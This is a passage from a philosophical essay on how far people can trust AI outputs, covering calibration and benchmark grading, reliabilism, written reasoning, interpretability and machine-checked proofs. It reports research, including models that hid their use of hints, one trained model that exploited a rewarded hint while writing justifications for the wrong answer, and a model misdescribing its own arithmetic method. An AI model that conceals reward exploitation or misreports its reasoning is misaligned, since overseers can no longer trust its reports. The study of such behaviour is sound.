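The Brier score also rewards honesty, because people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 70% sure of a yes and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, they can expect 0.30.

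If 20% of tired patients are short of iron, a doctor who told every tired patient that they had a 20% chance of it could be as well calibrated as one who ordered a ferritin test. But to be as sure as the evidence allows, the doctor would have to use the test.

People's confidence is a poor standard for AI systems to copy. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025), which compares models' uncertainty with people's survey answers, points out that people can be completely certain or completely unsure whether or not they are right. A model that matched people's uncertainty would be useful for predicting what they will say, but it would also be overconfident where they are.

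Language models can start out well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities the model assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning. Raters' preference for confident answers and the way developers grade their models may both contribute to this decline.

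### Grading that rewards guessing

Guessing raises an AI system's expected score on any test that marks "I don't know" as wrong, and such tests are common. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer containing false statements.

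They propose choosing a confidence level t, printing it in the question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that the expected score is above zero only when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2.) A model with 80% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one with 70% confidence has an expected score of −0.2 and should respond "I don't know". Here t is the acceptance threshold from the argument about inductive risk, and the test's designer sets the penalty for error.

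#### What happened when the penalty was visible

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

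| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with the check | Score with a stated one-point penalty, plain | Score with a stated one-point penalty, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when mistakes were penalized. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have rejected a change that reduced false answers.

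Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the researchers applied a one-point penalty without mentioning it, and 0.22 when they told it about the penalty. Some of its wrong answers were evidently guesses that it could withhold.

It didn't withhold enough of them, and neither did the others. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, and without the check, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time. At a penalty of 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of a model's answers were right, so the models were overconfident. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

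People also guess in exams, which is sensible because a blank earns nothing. Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, deducted points for wrong answers to discourage this. People mostly learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, and a model that only takes exams has no chance to learn it. A model that guesses is therefore behaving like a good examinee, but it departs from good practice when someone relies on the guess.

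Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. A model that obeys every stated threshold could still choose a bad threshold when a user asks about two medicines without specifying one. Stating the threshold, as the proposal does, tests whether a model can match its answers to the stakes, but not whether it can recognise them.

#### Two things called calibration

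Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" in a different sense when they write that a model that makes no false statements should be poorly calibrated. In their sense, a pretrained model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of its training text. Such a model produces birthdays, some of them wrong, because the text contains birthdays. A model that says "I don't know" instead no longer matches the text, but it can still be perfectly calibrated about birthdays in the sense used above.

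False answers therefore aren't inevitable. A database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator attached would never make anything up if it returned "I don't know" for everything else. But like the forecaster who always says 50%, it would be of little use to the woman with the blood results.

### Are human and machine uncertainty incompatible?

Kejriwal rejects an assumption this section has made so far, that a person's 70% confidence and a machine's can mean the same thing. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* (2026) sorts uncertainty by who holds it and whether they have expressed it.

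| | Internal | Communicated |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Degree of belief, which evidence should revise by Bayes' theorem | Hedges such as "probably" |
| Machine | Risk of error, as in a long-run frequency | Language that training on preferences has shaped |

Kejriwal argues that people assign uncertainty through a causal understanding of the world, while models do it by minimising risk over their training data, and that the two methods are fundamentally incompatible. A user who reads "probably" in a chatbot's answer takes it as a degree of belief, but on this view the word results from training that penalised the model for being wrong on past examples.

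Chatbots' hedges do warrant caution, because a model may learn to say "probably" if raters reward that tone. But a machine's confidence can still guide human belief, even though it arises differently from a person's. Weather forecasts come from simulations, and people sensibly use them to decide whether to take an umbrella. They can do so because the forecasts are calibrated. If you know that a system's 70% claims come true 70% of the time, and you know nothing else that bears on this one, you should be 70% sure of it. You can then use the Brier score to evaluate both the system's probabilities and your own degrees of belief against the same outcomes.

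However, the frequency must be measured on the kind of question being asked. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that an uncertainty figure can be trusted only for a stated target and under stated assumptions. A chatbot might be right on 90% of the exam questions it answers with 90% confidence, but much less often when it is equally confident about blood results that users type in without units. This is a serious practical difficulty, but human experts also face it when they work outside their specialism.

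The contents of the table are also oversimplified. People's degrees of belief often don't follow Bayes' theorem, and "machine internal uncertainty" isn't a single quantity. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that several common scores estimate regret, which is how much worse a model does than the best possible predictor. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has no regret, because no predictor could do better, but a model that gives Vienna a 50% chance of being Austria's capital has high regret. They compared standard methods on data that several people had labelled, and found that one method could be better than another at identifying regret but worse at a different task, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs.

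A machine's uncertainty doesn't have to be the kind Kejriwal describes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would assign probabilities to competing explanations of the data, favouring simpler ones, and revise those probabilities by Bayes' theorem. This is only a design, so it can't show that the approach works. But if such a machine is possible, the incompatibility comes from how developers train current models.

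#### When people read a machine's hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) provides some evidence on the communicated half of the table. In this experiment, people decided whether to accept what an AI partner told them. In one condition the researchers, who knew the right answers, added hedges to every wrong message and no others. People accepted 34% of the wrong messages, down from 59%, while their acceptance of right ones hardly changed (79% and 74%). They evidently understood the hedges and used them well.

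In another condition, hedges based on the model's internal uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong messages and 13 right ones, and acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but with so few messages it could easily be real. The problem seems to have been the model's limited ability to tell when it was wrong, since people responded well to correctly placed hedges. If human and machine uncertainty were incompatible in the way Kejriwal suggests, it is hard to see why better-placed hedges would help so much.

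*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* makes the related claim that models have "forced confidence", whereas people monitor their own thinking. The tests with visible penalties count against the strong form of this claim, that models can't monitor themselves at all. All four models monitored themselves badly, but they abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

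*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) recommends that models express doubt somewhat as people do, so that users find it intuitive. This seems right for word choice. If most patients take "probably" to mean about 70%, a chatbot should say "probably" when it is about 70% sure. But it shouldn't imitate how people arrive at that 70%, because the evidence is a better guide to confidence than human habit.

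## Whether a record of being right is justification enough

If the claims a system makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true 70% of the time, people can use them without knowing how the system arrives at them. Reliabilists think a good record in suitable conditions also justifies people in believing the system, even if nobody can follow the steps from input to output. Internalists think justification requires that someone can state reasons for the claim and that other people can challenge those reasons.

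### Steps that nobody can check

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every element of it that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person couldn't know them all, given human limits. A short program stops being opaque to a student once they read it. A large weather simulation is essentially opaque, because no group of people could retrace its calculations. Humphreys thinks this gives scientists a new problem, since they have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

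Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways of failing to know the steps. A person may have no access to them, or may have access but be unable to check them all. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet is usually in the first position, while its developers are in the second. The developers can print out every multiplication the model performs and still be unable to tell from the printout why it diagnosed iron deficiency.

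If justification required checking every step of a calculation, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek want to avoid this conclusion, so they look for grounds for trust outside the calculation.

### What makes a system reliable

Computational reliabilism applies Goldman's reliabilism to simulations, so that a reliable simulation justifies belief in its results. Goldman illustrated reliability with an espresso machine. A good cup makes the next one more likely to be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

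Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Programmers check that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists compare the results with measurements.
- Scientists build different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. For example, one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented whole populations linked by travel.
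- The methods used have a history of success or failure elsewhere.
- Experts judge whether the simulation makes sense. Durán and Formanek consider this the weakest source when it stands alone.

Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman, who holds that a believer needn't know that the process behind a belief is reliable. They say that a researcher who trusts a checking procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. For instance, a simulation that needs random numbers is worthless if the program that supplies them isn't random, so somebody has to vouch for that program too. They admit they can't say where this chain of vouching ends.

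*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. The main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of performance. Durán argues that this score gave nobody a reason to believe that any given person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either.

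The verdict is surely right, but it is awkward for a reliabilist. If the network really could sort new faces this well, simple reliabilism would count its classifications as justified. Durán's better objection, in a footnote, is that the network might not perform as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. Scientific knowledge is then relevant because it helps predict whether a system will stay accurate. If nothing known about crime explains why a face should reveal it, the network's success more likely comes from some accidental difference between the two sets of photographs.

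#### Judging a doctor and a machine together

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the theory to people who work with an AI system. On their account, a patient is justified in accepting a prediction that a doctor and a system made together if and only if their way of working together is reliable for that task. One sign of this is complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either partner alone:

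error of the pair < min(error of the doctor, error of the system)

A doctor and an AI system have complementarity if they make fewer mistakes together than either would alone. For example, the doctor might misread 20% of scans and the system 15%, while the pair misreads only 10%. But a pair that misreads 40% also has complementarity if its members alone would misread 50% and 45%, and no patient should trust that pair. A pair can also be reliable without complementarity. If the system never made a mistake, a doctor who always deferred to it would be right every time, but the pair would do no better than the system alone.

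Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, as evidence of reliability but not proof. They also want to know whether the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and tells doctors when the system changes. These requirements matter because adding a person often doesn't help. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which human-AI pairs frequently did better than people alone but, on average, not better than the stronger partner.

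### The clairvoyant and the man with the thermometer

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism concerns Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought that Norman wasn't justified, although his belief came from a reliable process.

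The case can be restated for a black-box model. A nurse finds an unlabelled program on a hospital computer and types in a patient's details. The program prints "iron deficiency", and the nurse believes it. The program is right 99% of the time, but nobody in the hospital knows this. Most people would say the nurse was reckless.

In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head. It gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he has no idea why he has them. A modern Truetemp might be a doctor whose software silently adds a model's risk estimates to the doctor's notes. The doctor later reads the estimates, mistakes them for their own earlier judgements, and believes them. The estimates are accurate, but the doctor doesn't know there is anything to check.

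The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies by Goldman. One distinguishes strong justification, which comes from a process that really is reliable, from weak justification, which comes from a process that the believer's community considers reliable. Norman has only strong justification, while someone who trusts a popular but inaccurate chatbot may have only weak justification. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer's story leaves out so much that readers fill it in with mistaken assumptions.

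Whether or not these replies save reliabilism as a general theory, the cases are a weaker objection to trusting AI than they first seem. A biologist who believes AlphaFold2's prediction knows that its earlier predictions matched experiments, and can give that as a reason for critics to challenge. Norman and the nurse have no such reason. Under Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism, the nurse's belief would also be unjustified, because the nurse couldn't say why anyone should trust the program.

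So the cases count against relying on a system whose record is unknown, and an internalist could accept a belief based on a known record. The two sides still dispute whether "it is usually right" is a good enough reason, or whether someone must also have reasons for the particular answer.

Requiring reasons for each answer has its own counterexample. Some people can reliably tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. They seem to know which chicks are male, and a farmer who has watched them work for years seems justified in believing them.

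### Which cases does the record cover?

A record of being right covers some class of cases, but any single case belongs to many classes, and each may have a different rate of success. Philosophers call this the generality problem. When Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree, the process could be described as vision, vision in good light, or recognising maples from indoors.

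The face-sorting network shows how much the choice matters. Its score of 0.954 is the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán reads it as the share of faces classified correctly, which is a different quantity. But suppose the network did label 95% of each group correctly. About 730 of its 1,850 photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, and the other 1,120 showed people who weren't. It would label about 694 of the first group and 56 of the second as criminals, so 93% of those labels would be correct. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, the same network would label 95 criminals and 495 other people as criminals, so only 16% of those labels would be correct.

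A narrower class matches the user's case more closely but contains fewer past cases, so the chatbot's success rate is harder to estimate. For the woman with the blood results, a narrow class might be tired women of her age with low ferritin and small red cells. If a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 medical questions right, its true rate is probably between 88% and 92%. If it gets 18 of 20 right in her narrow class, the rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Choosing a class requires judgement about which differences are likely to matter, such as whether the user typed in the units, and a count of past successes isn't enough to make that judgement. This seems to me a real gap in the simplest reliabilism, though statisticians deal with it every day.

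A system's record in one place may also not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments and, according to Durán, did well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. Some of the local doctors could have been wrong, but a hospital in Seoul would still have been unwise to rely on the American record.

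A track record can also mislead when reliability changes over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so someone who judged them by their whole history would trust them too little. The danger is greater with chatbots, because a developer can replace the model overnight without changing its name. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a related difficulty for doctors. Computational reliabilism suggests that when a doctor and a system disagree, the doctor should go with whichever is more reliable, but hospitals already use systems in cases where nobody knows which is more reliable.

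People can also fool themselves about a record. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne looks at her fuel gauge, sees "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right again. After many such observations she decides that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank. A user who tests a chatbot by asking whether its last answer was correct is doing something similar, though the test is slightly better because the reply will sometimes be no.

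### The demand for reasons

The woman couldn't learn from even a perfect record which of her blood results supports the diagnosis. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) regards this as a serious loss and defends an internalist standard, on which a belief can be knowledge only if reasons support it. For Hila, the highest form of knowledge is reflective knowledge, in which people also know how they came to believe something and why that method can be trusted.

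According to Hila, language models have something closer to what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which is reliable but comes without an understanding of its grounds. People worked out the reasons, and the models reliably pass on the results.

Hila applies the standard of justification to communities, so no one needs to have reasons for everything. Each person reasons carefully in their own field and monitors the sources they rely on elsewhere. A commuter who knows no structural engineering is justified in crossing a bridge because engineers have done the work and other people can hold them to account. But if engineers start accepting a model's answers because it is usually right, they will be in the same position as the commuter, and eventually nobody may know why the bridge stands up.

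This account explains persuasively why reasons matter, without requiring the impossible of individuals. Unlike a record of being right alone, reasons let people correct a method when it fails, extend it to new cases, and notice when a textbook is wrong.

Hila's description of the models is less persuasive. AlphaFold2, though not a language model, shows that a trained network can do more than pass on conclusions people have already justified, since nobody had worked out most of the 200 million structures it predicted. The language models that found new mathematical results in 2026 show the same thing. Hila allows that models can find new patterns but says people must explain them before they count as knowledge. That seems too strict for a protein's shape. If an experiment confirms the prediction, biologists know the shape, even if nobody can explain how the model found it.

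#### People misreport their reasons too

Internalism assumes that people can identify their own reasons by reflection. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave evidence that they often can't. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

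If justification depends on stating the real cause of a belief, many ordinary human beliefs aren't justified. An internalist could reply that stated reasons can be good whether or not they caused the belief. A juror may vote to convict out of dislike for the defendant and then point to the defendant's fingerprints on the weapon. The fingerprints are still evidence, and the other jurors can examine them.

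The same reply is a partial defense of the chatbot that misread the woman's ferritin. Suppose its answer cites low ferritin and small red cells. She can compare both numbers with the ranges on her laboratory report and see that they are low. She then has good reasons for her belief, even though the chatbot reached its answer by a mistake. But she may not be able to check the answer to her next question. To decide whether to trust the chatbot then, she needs to know how it really works, and she can't learn that from a good argument that played no part in its answer.

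### Do language models form judgements at all?

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* goes further than Hila, arguing that language models don't form beliefs or judgements of any kind. It lists seven ways they differ from people.

| Difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make out objects, people and intentions | Split text into fragments |
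| Experience | Use memories, concepts and a feel for how things and people behave | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no goals of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what would have happened otherwise | Depend on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Answer for their judgements | Have nothing at stake |

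In the underlying argument, writing is a walk through a network of words. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and picks one. This procedure weighs how likely a continuation is, not whether it is true. The model can therefore give a false answer without malfunctioning and a true one without having judged anything. This is why Epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation, is supposed to persist even when a model is accurate.

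Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it, which sets a person with colleagues, instruments and institutions against a model without its search tools, its developers or the people who check its output. Much human reliability comes from written records, replication and review, which exist because individuals reason badly on their own. They also point out that a telescope doesn't perceive and a database doesn't remember its past, yet both help produce knowledge. In their view, evaluation should cover the whole practice of prompting, checking and using what a model writes.

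This objection seems right about justification, and it fits well with how Ferrario and colleagues evaluate doctors and systems together. But it doesn't show that models form judgements, and Cabitza and Colombo agree that models have no understanding or responsibility.

However, the argument from next-word prediction is weaker than it looks, because a description of neurons firing when their inputs pass a threshold wouldn't mention truth either, yet people make judgements. Whether a model distinguishes true from false depends on what its calculations represent. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that simple true and false statements produced distinguishable patterns inside language models, and that changing those patterns could make a model treat a false statement as true. Other researchers have found that similar methods fail on sentences as simple as negations,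 so Marks and Tegmark's result is some evidence of an internal difference between true and false, but far from a complete account.

Some of the seven differences also look less secure after 2026. Beisbart mentions OpenAI's claim that a system of 10,000 agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and notes that disputes about the discovery remain. If the agents found the proof themselves, they had to choose which lines of attack to pursue and which to abandon, on a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. That looks a good deal like evaluation. At the least, it is hard to describe as repeating what usually comes next in human writing. A defender of these differences could answer that a separate program did the judging when it checked the proof, but a checker can only accept or reject what it receives.

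AI systems and people may well still differ in motivation and value. A chatbot doesn't lose its job or its friends when it is wrong. It isn't obvious that this matters for justification, since people often prefer a judge with no personal stake in the case. It matters more for responsibility, because someone must answer for the chatbot's mistakes.

### Is a model's written reasoning its real reasoning?

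Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it shows why the model gave its answer. Faithful reasoning would give internalists much of what they ask for.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the model's reasoning should have mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

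In a second experiment, they trained a model on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Instead, it often constructed an argument for the wrong answer. A reader who saw only the argument could not have told that the answer came from the hint.

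These models resemble the shoppers with the stockings, but only up to a point. They can easily use a hint of this kind without writing anything down. When the evaluation group METR repeated the experiment in 2025 with clues too complicated to use without working through them, the written reasoning nearly always revealed the clue. A model that has to write out its working can't easily hide it. Written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to a long calculation than to a bias that affects a quick choice. A chatbot's tendency to agree with the woman is a bias of the second kind, so its written reasoning may not reveal it to her.

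#### Looking inside instead

If the written reasons may be wrong, researchers can try to find the real ones in the model's internal activity, which is called interpretability research. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had evidently learned this explanation separately from the method it used.

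The answer was right and the method was reliable, so a reliabilist would consider it justified. An internalist would at least have learned what method the model really used, though from the researchers rather than from the model.

Specialists needed considerable effort to trace how a model adds two-digit numbers, and a medical diagnosis is far more complicated. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team is moving away from that goal towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

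The worry about reliability makes the two theories of justification hard to separate. A translation of a model's activity would give an internalist reasons to examine, but the translator is another opaque system, and its fluent sentences could be as misleading as the model's own. Someone has to find out how often the translations are right before relying on them. Researchers could test this as Chen and colleagues did, by planting a hint that they know affected the model's answer and counting how often the translation includes it.

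## Explanation and understanding when machines prove theorems

People deciding whether to trust an AI system usually want to know whether its answer is right and whether anyone understands why. Mathematics lets us separate these questions because a computer can check every logical step of a proof. After that check, hardly anyone doubts the theorem, so whatever else mathematicians want from the proof must be something other than correctness.

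They had several chances in 2026 to find out what that is. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Both proofs exist in a form a computer can check.

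### How Lean certifies a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice, the checking takes so many steps that only a computer can do it. Lean is the program mathematicians use most for this.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that 3 is odd. They first need a definition: a number n is odd if there is a whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. A proof must then supply a k that works. If it supplies 1, Lean checks that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1 and accepts. If it supplies 2, the equation becomes 3 = 5 and Lean rejects the proof. A proof that every odd number has an odd square has to supply a formula instead of a number. The formula is 2k² + 2k, because

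(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

Lean treats each statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof as an item of that type. Checking a proof is much like checking that a program never puts text where a number belongs. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check, and it applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Proofs can also cite the nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's library, mathlib.

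Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines, so no one is likely to read all of it.

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture, and the developers fixed the error an hour after someone reported it (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now comes with four extra checkers, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them has a proof of its own consistency. Mathematicians used that checker on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as its creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). The official kernel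 checked the consistency proof, so trust in one program still depends on trust in another, the problem that troubled Durán and Formanek. But a false proof would now have to pass the checks of several programs with different bugs.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right, but mathematicians appealed to authority long before Lean. They can't check every result they build on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean is a better authority than most journals, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, which should satisfy a reliabilist.

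### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a formal translation can differ from the original theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line translation that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) point out that an AI system could use the same mistake to produce a certified proof that Fermat was wrong.

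Readers can also mistake what a file of Lean code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

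Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed to state that theorem run to about 5,600 lines. Xena had not yet found anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence because most mistakes in the definitions would make such an intricate theorem false, so no proof would pass. But a mistake could also make the theorem easier to prove, so somebody should still read the definitions.

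*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the proof written in ordinary mathematical English. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But someone who reads the written proof to learn why the equations blow up may be studying a different argument from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate mathematical prose in every case. This general result matters less than the mismatch, because it covers every possible text, however ambiguous, and mathematicians translate particular statements all the time.

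### What understanding adds to a proof

Adding up the first few odd numbers always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof uses algebra. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², the next one is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the pattern continues. Another proof uses a picture. An L-shaped border along two sides of an n by n square of tiles needs 2n + 1 tiles, which is the next odd number, and turns it into a square with n + 1 tiles on each side.

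Lean would certify both proofs, and they are equally correct. But someone who has the picture can say why squares appear, which someone who has only checked the algebra may not be able to do. They can also adapt the picture to a new question, such as what happens when you add even numbers instead. The picture then starts with a rectangle of 1 by 2 tiles, and each border has one more tile than the matching border in the odd-number picture, so the tiles always form a rectangle. For example, 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 = 4 × 5. Someone who has the picture can explain both results to a ten-year-old.

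A reasonable test of understanding is whether someone can answer questions about why a result holds, work out what happens when the conditions change, and explain the result to someone else. These abilities come in degrees, and a person may have one without the others. Other people can check them, so the test doesn't rely on a feeling of insight.

In research, the same abilities let a mathematician say which part of a long proof contains the key ideas and which parts are routine. Klowden and Tao worry that AI systems trained only to pass formal checks will produce "odorless" proofs, which are correct but give little sense of why they work or where else the method might apply. Human proofs usually give some sense of both because mathematicians needed it to find the proof, but Lean accepts proofs without it.

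Checking a proof formally can still help people understand it. Lee (2026) recalls in *(auto)formalization, but why* that Peter Scholze asked in 2020 for help checking a proof he wasn't sure about, and that volunteers finished formalising it in July 2022. Scholze has said the work helped him see why his argument worked. But people did that formalisation slowly, by hand, and talked to each other throughout. If an AI system did the same job overnight, people might learn nothing from it.

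### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a version of this argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases and had a computer check them, which took about 1,200 hours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Nobody could read through it and be convinced, as a mathematician can with a traditional proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that computers work, just as belief in a result in physics rests on evidence that the instruments work. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts to justify new ones with the words "Simon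 says". The other Martians come to accept this as proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, and differed mainly in that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

That evidence is much better now. Mathematicians have since checked the four-colour theorem in a proof assistant. Klowden and Tao describe other ways the field adapted, such as publishing code that others can rerun and keeping calculations separate from ideas. If the objection had been only about correctness, it should have faded completely.

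The mathematician William Thurston thought the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was controversial mainly because mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that its conclusion is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that few people had doubted the theorem.

Thurston also had a personal reason to care. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject and warned students away from it. He thought interesting questions remained, but he had produced results without giving other people the background they needed to work on the next ones. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into spreading his way of thinking. Since one person could drive others out of a field this way, it is reasonable to worry that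 ten thousand AI agents could too.

### Is solving problems the point?

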